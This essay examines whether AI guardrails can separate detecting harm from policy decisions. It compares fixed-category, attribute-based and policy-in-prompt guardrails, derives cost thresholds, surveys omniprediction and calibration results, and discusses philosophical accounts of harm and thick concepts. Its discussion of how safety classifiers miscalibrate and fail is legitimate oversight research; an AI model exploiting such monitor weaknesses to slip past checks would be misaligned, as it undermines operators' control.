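# Can detecting harm be separated from deciding what is forbidden?

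## What it means to separate detecting harm from forbidding it

A guardrail is a model that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system and flags or blocks some of it. With a chatbot, a guardrail may check the user's question before it reaches the chatbot, the answer before it reaches the user, or both. Similar models screen posts on social networks, and newer ones monitor agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending a document or changing a record.

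Most guardrails come with a taxonomy, which is a list of defined risk categories such as drug crimes, defamation and malicious code. Given a text, the guardrail outputs a category, or just "safe" or "unsafe", often with a score between 0 and 1. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the label. Content that scores at or above a threshold counts as unsafe.

A policy sets which risks to block, and policies differ a lot between operators, the companies or people who run a guardrail inside a product. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) gives the examples of a financial institution that worries mostly about leaked data and fraudulent advice, and a creative-writing platform that would rather turn off political filtering.

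The older way of building a guardrail handles this variety badly. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it, developers collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, sort them under a policy written beforehand, and train a classifier on them. The classifier never receives the text of the policy. It learns to approximate the policy from whatever the "unsafe" examples have in common, and developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

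A guardrail can be split into a detection layer, which identifies the risks in the content, and a policy layer, which determines which of those risks to block. If the two are cleanly separated, an operator can replace the policy while the guardrail is running, without retraining anything.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) state this idea unusually directly in *YuFeng-XGuard*, which describes a guardrail from the Chinese company Alibaba. They say the system separates "what the text implies" from "what the product wants to block". Such a separation should be convenient for engineers, but the wording also implies a more philosophical claim, that nobody's wants enter into the judgment until the system decides what to block. Whether that is true of a given guardrail depends on how it works inside, and there are at least three quite different designs.

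### Fixed categories with switches and thresholds

OpenGuardrails, an open-source platform, accepts a small configuration with every request. The configuration lists the categories to check (sexual, political, violent, data leakage and others) and sets a threshold, $\tau$. The model then produces one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model produces a word it computes a raw number for each candidate. Writing $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the two numbers that matter, the score is

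$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

and the verdict is "unsafe" whenever $p_{\text{unsafe}} \geq \tau$. Suppose a text scores 0.4. With $\tau = 0.3$ the guardrail flags it, and with $\tau = 0.5$ or $0.7$ it passes. (Wang and Li label these three settings low, medium and high. It is the threshold that is low or high, so the "low" setting flags the most.) The score is 0.4 in every case, and only the operator's tolerance differs.

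The category switches separate detection from prohibition less cleanly than the threshold, which applies only after detection. According to Wang and Li, the configuration adjusts the prompt template as well as the interpretation of the score. An operator who switches off political content therefore also changes the text that the model receives, which could change the score for the same post.

YuFeng-XGuard's default mode is similar. The prompt lists 28 risk categories plus "safe", and the model answers with a single token (a word or fragment of a word) that stands for one of them. The probability of that token is the score. Each category has its own threshold, so an operator could require near-certainty before blocking something as defamation but a much lower score before blocking a threat. If someone needs a justification, such as for an audit, the model can then write one.

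The prompt doesn't define the built-in categories. Lin and colleagues say that the model learns the standards for them "implicitly" during training. An operator can therefore adjust how strictly the model treats "Social Ethics", one of the 28 categories, but in this mode cannot read or edit the category's boundary. The training examples came from many public datasets, each with its own implicit safety standard, and larger language models relabelled them all under one taxonomy. Some new labels contradicted the old ones, changing safe to unsafe or the reverse, and the team dropped a portion of these conflicting examples, about 10% of the data, to get a more coherent signal. This was sensible engineering, but it means that the system's "perception" follows a standard its builders settled on after finding that the sources disagreed.

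Other systems with a similar design report more numbers. In *SAGE* (2026), the detection output contains probabilities for six risk domains, such as fraud and harassment, along with severity, actionability, uncertainty and the quality of the evidence. A separate signed file sets the maximum risk the system may accept.

### Attributes and executable rules

Detecting harm can be separated more cleanly from forbidding it if the detection layer reports plain facts about the content instead of risks. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) took this approach to build PolicyShiftBench, a test set for image guardrails. They start from attributes, each a single finding about the content, such as whether an image contains a license plate. They call these "atomic facts about the image, not moderation decisions".

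The labelling goes like this. Three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about an image, and a majority vote settles each answer. A short piece of code, one for each policy, takes the answers and returns "block" or "pass". In symbols,

$$\text{verdict} = f_p(A(x))$$

where $x$ is the content, $A$ reports its attributes, and $f_p$ applies policy $p$. The important thing about the formula is where $p$ does not appear. It is nowhere inside $A$, so a change of policy cannot reach the findings.

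In the benchmark's category for regulated goods, $A(x)$ consists of seven yes-or-no answers. For a photograph of a lit cigarette in an ashtray, the answer for tobacco products is "yes", and the answers for cannabis, hard drugs, medical drugs, alcohol, a laboratory or educational setting, and a person consuming something are "no". The family-friendly policy blocks any image with hard drugs, cannabis or tobacco, so it blocks the photograph. The permissive regional policy, whose examples in the catalogue are Canada, Thailand and California, blocks only hard drugs, so it allows the photograph. A policy flip is a pair of cases like this, with the same content but different policies, where the correct verdict changes.

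This case is easy because an anti-smoking campaigner and a tobacconist would answer the seven questions the same way. They want different things done about the photograph, so they would write different rules. The catalogue also has a policy for online pharmacies, which permits tobacco on display but blocks any act of consumption. It allows the photograph of the ashtray but blocks one of somebody smoking the same cigarette.

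A policy can also use attributes that record context, such as a medical or artistic setting, to allow an image it would otherwise block. For example, a policy for medical reference material allows nudity in an anatomy textbook, but the strict family policy does not.

The three models all gave the same answer in 97.5% of 475,569 attribute decisions. This is decent evidence that the questions have stable answers, but weaker evidence that the answers are free of judgment, since models with similar training could share the same slant. Someone also has to choose the questions, and the pharmacy policy works only because the list already had an entry for consumption.

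Song and colleagues use this machinery to produce correct answers for training and testing. PolicyShiftGuard, the guardrail they then train, takes the image and the written policies together and returns a verdict without running the machinery. *VEPA* (October 2026), a system for agents, comes closer to running executable rules directly. It applies them to structured records of what an agent did, with no language model interpreting the records at that point, and the rules allow, refuse or abstain. When no rule covers an event, a fallback can take over.

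### The policy inside the prompt

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes "two inputs at once", a policy and the content to classify under it. The policy is ordinary prose, and the operator changes it by editing the text. A video game forum could write a policy about cheating, and a reviews site one about fake reviews. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) accompanied a set of ready-made policies about teenagers' safety, written as prompts for this model.

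This approach is attractive because a policy can cover things that no harm taxonomy lists. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) mentions Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. "Do not offer refunds" is a good rule for an airline, but it doesn't belong in a list of harms such as violence and self-harm. The DynaGuard model estimates $P(y \mid r, x)$, the probability of a compliance label $y$ given the rules $r$ and the dialogue $x$. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a similar model for images and text. It compares the content with each rule in the active policy, then returns a label, the rule that the content triggered and, if wanted, its reasoning. It may label content as safe if the active policy does not cover the risk. A guardrail whose only rule concerns gambling adverts could thus return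 "safe" for a request to build a bomb, and that label would be correct under its policy.

Nothing in this design corresponds to $A(x)$. The model takes in a policy and content and returns a verdict, with no separate detection output that an auditor could inspect or compare across policies. The reasoning these models often write out is a poor substitute for that output, because they generate it with the policy already in the prompt. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail for agents published in September, does not present its written analysis as a verified account of the model's internal computation. Its reinforcement learning rewards a correct verdict without independently checking whether the analysis is factually right.

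Feng and colleagues also give a good example of why one might want the policy in view from the start. An agent tries to perform some operation with a tool, and the attempt fails. Under a rule against attempting the operation this is a violation, and under a rule against completing it there is none. Which detail of the record matters depends on the rule. (A list of attributes could hold "attempted" and "completed" as separate entries, but only if its author thought of the distinction beforehand.)

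This bears on YuFeng-XGuard because the claim about "what the text implies" belongs to a feature called Dynamic Policy, which puts the operator's rules in the prompt, below the category list and above the text. One sample rule tells the model to answer "Medicine" only when a text encourages people to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels, and otherwise to answer "safe". The default taxonomy puts unqualified medical advice under Medicine, but under this rule the model should label a text containing it "safe", so changing the policy changes what the model reports about the text.

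In another of the team's examples, an online shop adds a new category for restricted merchandise, including hunting tools and wildlife. Someone asks for three selling points for a mousetrap that also catches weasels. The model assigns the request to the new category with a confidence of 0.67. That score did not exist before the operator wrote the rule, so it can hardly be a measure of the request that is independent of policy.

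Lin and colleagues trained YuFeng-XGuard to follow a written rule over the usual reputation of the content. To do this, they had another model write rules that either preserved or reversed the original verdict on a text. Making the verdict depend on the written rule is a useful separation, but it differs from the one the slogan suggests, in which a report on the text stays the same when the rules change.

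Some deployments mix the designs. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content related to biology and self-harm, then has Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, apply the detailed policy to it. The first stage produces an output that one could inspect, though it is coarse.

### Modular, invariant, neutral

People who call a guardrail "decoupled" can mean any of three things, and mixing them up causes much confusion. A guardrail is *modular* if an operator can change the policy without retraining. It is *invariant* if its detection output stays the same when the policy changes. It is *neutral* if its detection output contains no judgment about what should be forbidden.

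Modularity is common and fairly easy to establish. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), an October account of running guardrails in production, recommends separating policy changes from infrastructure changes, with each new version of a guardrail written as a configuration change that colleagues review. This recommendation concerns only modularity. In *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), also from October, a model picks the applicable policy from an editable tree and then classifies an agent's behaviour conditioned on that policy. The tree makes the policy easy to edit, but the classification depends on the policy by design.

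Invariance is a stronger property. One can test for it by running the same content under two policies and checking whether the detection layer's output stays the same. The attribute design is invariant by construction. A guardrail with a fixed list of categories is invariant as long as the operator changes only the thresholds. When the policy is in the prompt, there is no separate detection output to compare.

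The newest system to advertise separation shows how much a system can do with these two properties. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, published in November by a team at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, call their method "policy-decoupled". A model called NoteCap turns each post into a structured summary: a few verbatim excerpts, the core claim, the topic and subtopic, and the type of expression. A second model converts the summary into a list of numbers, so that software can measure how similar two posts are. In the reported set-up, the system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 past cases. It counts the labels of those that are similar enough and gives the new post the most common one. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer.

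The operator changes the policy by relabelling cases or adjusting how similar a case must be to a post to count in the vote, while NoteCap stays frozen. The system is therefore modular, and the summaries are also invariant because changes to the library can't alter them. Lu and colleagues based the design on their observation that the meaning of posts stays relatively stable while policies change. They trained NoteCap to organise content and preserve evidence rather than to predict any particular policy's final labels.

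But NoteCap chooses which excerpts to keep by ranking their estimated relevance to "potential moderation risk". A sentence that nobody at Xiaohongshu would think of moderating is less likely to be kept. Some idea of what is worth forbidding therefore shapes the summary before any case gets a vote, even if that idea is broad enough that many policies could share it. Invariance doesn't prevent this. A frozen detector that embodies one community's sense of indecency will report the same thing under every policy, and each report will include that community's judgment.

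This is why the main dispute is over neutrality. Engineers can demonstrate the other two properties on a running system, but rerunning it under a second policy won't reveal a judgment that is present under both. The cigarette example suggests that findings can be neutral at least sometimes. But the same catalogue has an attribute for whether the text in an image contains hate speech, and it is much less obvious that people with opposed policies would fill it in the same way.

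Some people think detecting harm can be separated from forbidding it, because a detection layer can report findings that people can accept even if they disagree about what to do, and the policy can contain all the judgments about blocking. Others think harm categories already contain judgments, so reporting "hate speech" or "exploitation" is already beginning to condemn it. A third view is that the line between detection and policy mainly divides authority between the guardrail's builder and its operator by settling which questions each one answers, much as the line between fact and law does for juries and judges.

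## The case that detection and policy can be separated

People who want to separate detection from policy mostly have good practical reasons. Different products have different rules. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the social network X permits consensual adult content if it is properly labeled, while some Reddit communities want only posts suitable for a general audience. Rules also vary by age group and country. A company with four products, two age groups and ten countries could need eighty policies, and if each policy is built into a classifier, it could need eighty classifiers.

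Separation also makes policy changes faster, because the operator can edit a threshold or a rule instead of retraining a classifier. The edit might take a few hours, including review. *YuFeng-XGuard* gives this speed as a main reason for its design, since safety requirements keep changing after a product launches.

Separation should also help auditors. Suppose a guardrail blocks a pharmacist's question about lethal doses. If the log shows a score of 0.95 for self-harm, the detector probably misread the question, and its builder should look into it. If the log shows 0.15 and the operator's threshold is 0.1, the detector behaved reasonably and the operator's caution caused the block. A log that contains only the word "unsafe" can't distinguish the two. (One case doesn't settle much, though. If a detector's scores of 0.95 are accurate, one in twenty of those posts will still be harmless, so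 an auditor needs many cases to show that the detector is at fault.)

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about robotics in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. They propose one layer that assesses risk and another that intervenes, partly so that engineers can verify and update the safety mechanisms independently. This is only an analogy, because their main concern is to keep the guardrail separate from the model that controls the robot.

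### Moving the preferences into the costs

All of this explains why someone would want to separate detection from policy, but not why it should be possible. The best argument that it is possible comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

Suppose a detector reports $p$, the probability that a post is harmful. The operator can make two mistakes: blocking a harmless post, which is a false alarm, or letting a harmful post through, which is a miss. The operator puts a cost on each mistake, and correct decisions cost nothing. If it blocks the post, it has made a false alarm with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$. If it allows the post, its expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Blocking is at least as cheap as allowing when

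$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}} \leq p\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

which rearranges to

$$p \geq t, \qquad t = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Suppose the operator of a forum for adult novelists considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, so its threshold for blocking is $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. The operator of a homework helper for children considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. If a post has a score of 0.3, the expected loss from blocking it is 0.7 for both operators. The expected loss from allowing it is 0.3 for the forum, which therefore allows the post, and $0.3 \times 9 = 2.7$ for the homework helper, which blocks it.

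The score is 0.3 for both operators. They disagree about how bad each mistake is, and that disagreement affects only $t$. Neither has to tell the detector's builder how bad it considers each mistake, or even know this when the builder trains the detector. Some philosophers deny that anyone can arrive at $p$ without making value judgments, but the derivation at least puts the operator's own preferences in $t$ instead.

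The argument works only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the posts with a score of 0.3 really are harmful, and likewise for every other score. If a calibrated detector gives 100 posts a score of 0.1, ten of them are harmful. The homework helper treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, so blocking all 100 posts (90 false alarms) is as bad as allowing them all (ten misses), which makes 0.1 its break-even point. But if only two of the posts are harmful, blocking them all produces 98 false alarms, while allowing them all produces two misses, which are only as bad as 18 false alarms. An operator that blocks them makes a bad decision even though its threshold is right for its values. It could raise the threshold to compensate, but then a single number would combine its preferences with a correction for the detector's mistakes, and an auditor could no longer tell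 them apart.

This also means that one can't always infer an operator's values from its threshold. The experiments in *YuFeng-XGuard* use a threshold of 0.5 for users' prompts and 0.8 for chatbots' answers. If the scores were calibrated, 0.8 would imply that wrongly blocking an answer was judged four times as bad as letting a harmful one through. If they weren't, the higher threshold might only be correcting for scores that are too high.

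### One predictor for many operators

Calibration alone doesn't show that detection and policy can be separated. If 5% of posts are harmful, a detector that gives every post a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones. An operator deciding whether to share a detector needs to know whether it would do better by training its own classifier, based on how it weighs missed harm against false alarms.

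Changing a classifier's threshold is often not enough to adapt it to another operator's policy. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that can be adapted to posts. Suppose that each post has two measured features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and is harmful with probability $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. A classifier separates harmful posts from harmless ones with a straight line. The best angle for the line depends on how bad the operator considers flagging a harmless post relative to missing a harmful one. Changing the threshold shifts the line without turning it, so a classifier trained for one operator can't produce the best line for another who weighs these errors differently.

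If the detector reported the true probability for every post, no operator could do better by training its own classifier. In general, nobody can learn the true probabilities from a finite sample. An omnipredictor is a substitute that one can learn. It is a single predictor $f$ that does nearly as well, for every loss function in some large family, as the best classifier from a chosen collection $\mathcal{C}$. (A loss function assigns a cost to each combination of decision and outcome. The two costs above define one.) In symbols, for every loss $\ell$ in the family,

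$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, k_\ell(f(x)))] \leq \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, c(x))] + \delta$$

where $y$ is 1 if the content $x$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't, $\delta$ is a small error, and $k_\ell$ is a simple rule that turns a score into a decision. For the forum and the homework helper, $k_\ell$ is just the threshold. Each operator applies its own $k_\ell$ afterwards and needs no data to do so.

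Multicalibration is the way to get an omnipredictor. Algorithmic fairness researchers introduced it in 2018 to stop predictors from being accurate on average but wrong about minorities. A multicalibrated detector is calibrated within every group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap. About 30% of all posts that score 0.3 should be harmful, and the same should hold among posts in Spanish, posts about medicine, and Spanish posts about medicine, if those groups are in the collection.

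Gopalan and colleagues use a slightly more general version. They divide the content into cells and give everything in a cell the same score, which is the fraction of the cell that is harmful. The division is multicalibrated if, on average over the cells,

$$|\mathrm{Cov}[c(x), y]| \leq \alpha$$

inside each cell, for every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$. In words, once you know a post's score, no classifier in the collection can tell you much more about whether the post is harmful.

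Gopalan and colleagues prove that if the division is multicalibrated, the score is an omnipredictor for every convex loss function that doesn't change too steeply. For losses built from a false-alarm penalty and a miss penalty, the error $\delta$ is at most $2\alpha$ times the larger penalty. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the forum's average loss per post is within 0.002 of that of the best classifier in $\mathcal{C}$ for its purposes, and the homework helper's is within 0.018, where a false alarm has a penalty of 1.

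The proof compares the thresholded score with a rival classifier $c$, one cell at a time. Inside a cell, $c$ is nearly unrelated to harm, so by convexity its varying decisions do hardly any better than applying their average to the whole cell. The thresholded score already makes the best single decision for that cell, given the operator's costs, so $c$ can do hardly any better than the score. The same reasoning applies to every cell, and the costs are used only to choose the best single decision.

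I think of this as the strongest thing to be said for separation, so it matters that the guarantee is relative to $\mathcal{C}$.

If the collection contains only poor classifiers, the shared score may be no better than they are. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three yes-or-no features in which a score of 0.5 for everything is multicalibrated with respect to all linear functions of the features. Decisions based on that score are wrong half the time, while a simple cut-off on the number of "yes" features is wrong only a quarter of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover the cut-off because the cut-off isn't a linear function.

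Later work has shown how to learn omnipredictors from far fewer examples. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best classifier for one known loss takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, but a leading earlier method for omniprediction needed about $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, so halving the error took about a thousand times as much data instead of four times. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, closed nearly all of this gap, partly by showing that a weaker form of calibration is enough. Their result covers a very broad class of losses, including many that aren't convex, so learning one predictor for all the operators takes hardly more data than learning one for a single operator.

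Operators may differ in which users they care about as well as in how they weigh errors. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to any combination of a loss and a group from families fixed in advance. In its example, a hospital's intensive-care doctors, discharge planners and actuaries all use one prediction about a patient, but each group judges predictions by a different standard and for a different set of patients. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although the guarantee is looser for small groups.

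The most data-efficient of these methods produced randomised predictors. The same post could get different scores on two runs, so an auditor comparing its scores under two policies might see a change unrelated to either policy. In June, Noarov and Roth (2026) removed the randomness without significantly increasing the data required, in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models, using it to refine predictions about properties of a model's answers, such as whether they contain a safety violation. The groups it uses can represent topics like medicine.

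### What the argument assumes

The case for separation holds only if the detector is calibrated in every group that matters, its findings are detailed enough for every policy, and everyone accepts the same labels for which posts were harmful.

Calibration is something one can measure. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

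$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m|$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $m$. When Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guardrail models on twelve benchmarks, even the best average errors were 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for chatbots' responses. The models tended to be overconfident.

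Newer results are better but uneven. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the best guardrail had an average error of 8.75%, and some of the most accurate classifiers had less reliable confidence scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an error of 4.3% for a guardrail that outputs only a label. A single numerical adjustment reduced this to 1.5%. But for a guardrail that reasons before it answers, 99.8% of scores were zero or one, so the forum and the homework helper would get the same verdict on almost every post, however serious each kind of mistake is for them. Calibration therefore looks achievable, but an operator can't assume it, especially on unfamiliar content. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is correct, and on new datasets the best still had an error of about 20 percentage points.

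Good calibration overall can also hide bad calibration in particular groups. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes a classifier, trained in the ordinary way, that was almost perfectly calibrated on the whole dataset but significantly miscalibrated on every identity subgroup. If its scores ran too high for comments that mention Muslims, an operator using one threshold for all comments would block too many of those comments without having chosen to. An auditor can check each group on a short list, but richer collections of groups are much harder to check. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that even estimating the multicalibration error can be NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

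The findings also have to be detailed enough, because a policy can't use a distinction that the detector never reports. FlexBench, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues, sorts content into five tiers of severity, from benign to extreme. A strict operator accepts only benign content, a moderate one also accepts the low tier, and a loose one accepts the middle tier as well. Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, a guardrail that outputs "safe" or "unsafe", with a separately tuned threshold for each operator. Its F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms into one number out of 100, was 83.0 on prompts for the strict operator but 67.1 for the loose one.

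This makes sense because the score measures how sure the detector is that a post breaks the rules it learned in training, and it can be 99% sure about both a mild insult and a death threat. No threshold will then let a loose operator allow the insult and block the threat. Ding and colleagues trained their own model, FlexGuard, to report severity from 0 to 100 instead, and with tuned thresholds it scored 84.0 for the strict operator and 78.3 for the loose one. This supports separation, since one score served three policies fairly well. But a post with a severity of 40 does not have a 40% chance of being harmful, so the cost formula doesn't apply to severity scores. A defender of the decision-theoretic argument could have the detector report a probability for each severity tier, and each operator could then add up the probabilities of the tiers it considers unsafe. The mathematics would still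 work, because omnipredictors exist for labels with several values. Whether real categories are fine enough for the policies people want to write is an empirical question.

The shared label is the most disputed assumption. It is easy to accept in the hospital example, because the patient either dies within the period or doesn't, and the doctor and the actuary can both look it up. Harmful speech usually has no such record. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) uses a common test of multicalibration, a set of 447,998 online comments that crowd workers labelled as toxic or not. A detector that is perfectly calibrated on this dataset predicts what those workers would call toxic.

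FlexGuard's severity scale has the same difficulty. A language model following a rubric produced the training scores, and the team then adjusted them to agree with older datasets, so that everything previously labeled safe scored between 0 and 40 and everything labeled unsafe scored between 40 and 100. The dividing line at 40 therefore depends on earlier judgments about what is safe. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, calling definitions of harm "inherently normative".

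The cost formula can't account for disagreement about what counts as harm. Suppose the forum's operator thinks a crude joke about a religion is harmless and the homework helper's operator thinks it is harmful. They disagree about which decision would be a mistake, not about the cost of the same mistake. If the detector gives the joke a score of 0.3, each operator can reasonably ask whose definition of harm the 30% refers to.

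## The case that harm categories already contain judgments

The two operators could settle their argument about the joke if they had a definition of harm they could apply without first deciding what ought to be forbidden. Philosophers have looked for one for decades, and some think it doesn't exist, because calling something harmful is already partly judging it.

### Harm as a wrong and harm as being worse off

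Joel Feinberg gave the best-known account that builds a moral judgment into harm. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he asked which acts the criminal law may prohibit, starting from John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. Because almost everything people do has a bad effect on somebody, Feinberg limited the harms that matter to the law to setbacks to a person's interests that are also wrongs, meaning that they violate the person's rights. He knew this was narrower than everyday usage, and his essay *Harm and Self-Interest* allows that an earthquake can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense, though nobody has invaded anyone's interests. A detector built on his legal sense could not identify harm without assumptions about who has which rights.

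The main rival leaves rights out. On the counterfactual comparative account, which de Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, sets out and criticises, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. If $u$ measures how well off a person is, the event $e$ harms them when

$$u(\text{what happened}) < u(\text{what would have happened without } e)$$

Many philosophers think a theory of harm is better if it leaves out rights and wrongs. In another paper called *Harm*, Rabenberg finds no fault with the philosopher Ben Bradley's "amorality" requirement, that a theory of harm should not presuppose that harming is wrong.

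The two accounts disagree about fair competition. *Competition Wrongs* (Cornell 2020) quotes an example from the judge Richard Posner, in which A opens a gas station opposite B's and takes revenue from it. Suppose B loses $200,000 and has to close. On the counterfactual account, A has harmed B, because B would have been richer if A had not opened the station. On Feinberg's account, A has not harmed B, because B never had a right to those customers. If A had instead caused the same loss by destroying B's pumps, A would have harmed B on both accounts.

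A guardrail might have a category for economic harm. Suppose one user asks for help undercutting the prices of the gas station across the road, and another asks how to wreck its pumps. A detector based on the counterfactual account flags both requests, so the distinction between them has to be made in the policy. A detector based on Feinberg's account flags only the sabotage. Most operators would prefer the second result, but it requires building a view about what competitors owe each other into the detector.

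That view is sometimes more controversial than it is for gas stations. Cornell describes Leroy Azar, who in the 1970s followed the customers of his former employer, a Florida property broker, and persuaded them to cancel their purchases and buy from him. Federal law let the customers cancel within three days, so it is hard to say the broker had a right to those sales, yet a Florida court ruled against Azar. Cornell concludes that people can wrong each other without violating a right, whereas the legal philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Arthur Ripstein hold that every wrong involves a rights violation. Building a detector that reported only wrongful setbacks would require choosing between these views.

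One might therefore define harm as a setback to someone's interests, without requiring that the person was wronged. Perry (2003) recommends roughly this in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*. He thinks fault and rights bear on whether someone is to blame or must pay compensation, but that a person can do harm without being at fault or violating anyone's rights. However, he thinks that deciding what is in someone's interest "clearly involves substantive moral argument". An account of harm that leaves out rights still needs some idea of a good life to determine who is worse off.

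The formula also needs a baseline. In an example of Bradley's, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so by the formula Batman has harmed him, which seems wrong. De Villiers-Botha argues that such cases arise because people judge harm using ideas about well-being that the formula cannot accommodate. She concludes that the formula only appears to be neutral.

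Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, repair the formula by adding a default, $d$, for how well off the person should be in the comparison. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome $o$ instead of a better outcome $o'$, and $o$ also falls below the default:

$$u(o) < u(o') \quad \text{and} \quad u(o) < d$$

Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is not having them, and Batman does not harm him by keeping them. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and received a new set every season, his default would include the clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues say the same about tips. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one, even though the causes and effects are the same in both restaurants.

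Suppose the owner of the failed gas station has a well-being of 0.4, and would have had 0.8 without the competitor. The competitor harmed the owner if the default is 0.8, but not if the default is 0.4 on the grounds that anyone in an open market should expect rivals. Beckers and colleagues give no method for choosing the default, and consider it an advantage that people can disagree about it.

Some difficulties in defining harm don't come from values. If Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, the simple formula oddly implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues fix this with a better definition of causation, without appealing to ethics. The choice of what to compare an outcome with is harder to make neutral. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) uses a default action as the comparison. Beckers and colleagues object that, on this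 definition, a doctor whose default is to follow clinical guidelines does no harm when the recommended drug causes a terrible allergic reaction. Alastair Norcross goes further and argues that claims about harm only ever compare one act with another, a view that *Some Acts Really Harm* disputes.

A defender of separation can reply that the default $d$ is only a number, so the operator can set it in the policy layer, just as with the threshold, while the detector reports the likely outcomes. I think this reply works, but the detector would then report consequences rather than harm, and someone would still have to choose $u$. Beckers and colleagues point out that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, one might judge harm by the parent's idea of the child's good rather than the child's own.

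### Thick concepts

Guardrail categories usually have more specific names than "harm", such as harassment or exploitation, which can make them look more factual. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts that describe and evaluate at once "thick". "Selfish" is thick because it usually condemns an act but applies only if the act puts oneself ahead of others, while "wrong" is thin because it condemns an act without describing much of what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that Williams thought whether a thick concept applies depends on how the world is, and that when it applies it often gives people a reason to act.

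Hilary Putnam used the word "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) to argue that facts and values are entangled. A parent who calls a child's teacher cruel criticises the teacher without having to add that cruelty is bad. A historian can use the same word to explain why a king's subjects rebelled. Putnam denied that one could split the word's meaning into a neutral description and a separate value judgment.

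For a detection layer, the practical question is whether thick words have neutral equivalents. Philippa Foot suggested one for "rude": an act is rude if it offends by showing a lack of respect. A detector could look for acts that fit this definition and leave the disapproval to the policy. In 1981 John McDowell argued that such equivalents are not available in general. His disentangling argument, as it is usually known, goes as follows.

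1. Suppose one could separate an evaluative word into an attitude and a neutral description that fits exactly the same things.
2. Someone could then learn the description and pick out everything that competent speakers would apply the word to, without understanding the attitude.
3. Nobody can do this, because predicting how speakers will use the word requires understanding the attitude.
4. So one can't separate the word in this way.

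The argument depends almost entirely on step 3. McDowell asks the reader to imagine an outsider to a close-knit moral community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can't engage, even in imagination, with the sexual morality behind the word "lewd". The outsider could memorise which dances and paintings were lewd, but if lewd things have nothing in common apart from the reaction they are supposed to deserve, the list won't help with a new dance. Philosophers call this lack of any other common feature shapelessness.

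The outsider's problem is that he doesn't understand the community's outlook. Someone can understand an outlook without sharing it, so an anthropologist who thought the community's morality was ridiculous might still predict its verdicts very well. A classifier built on a language model is probably closer to the anthropologist, since the model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people praise and condemn things. If it correctly labels new posts as lewd, that isn't evidence against McDowell, because it may be relying on the community's outlook. A detector restricted to neutral attributes would be a better test. If it matched the community's verdicts on new and unusual cases, step 3 would look doubtful for the word "lewd".

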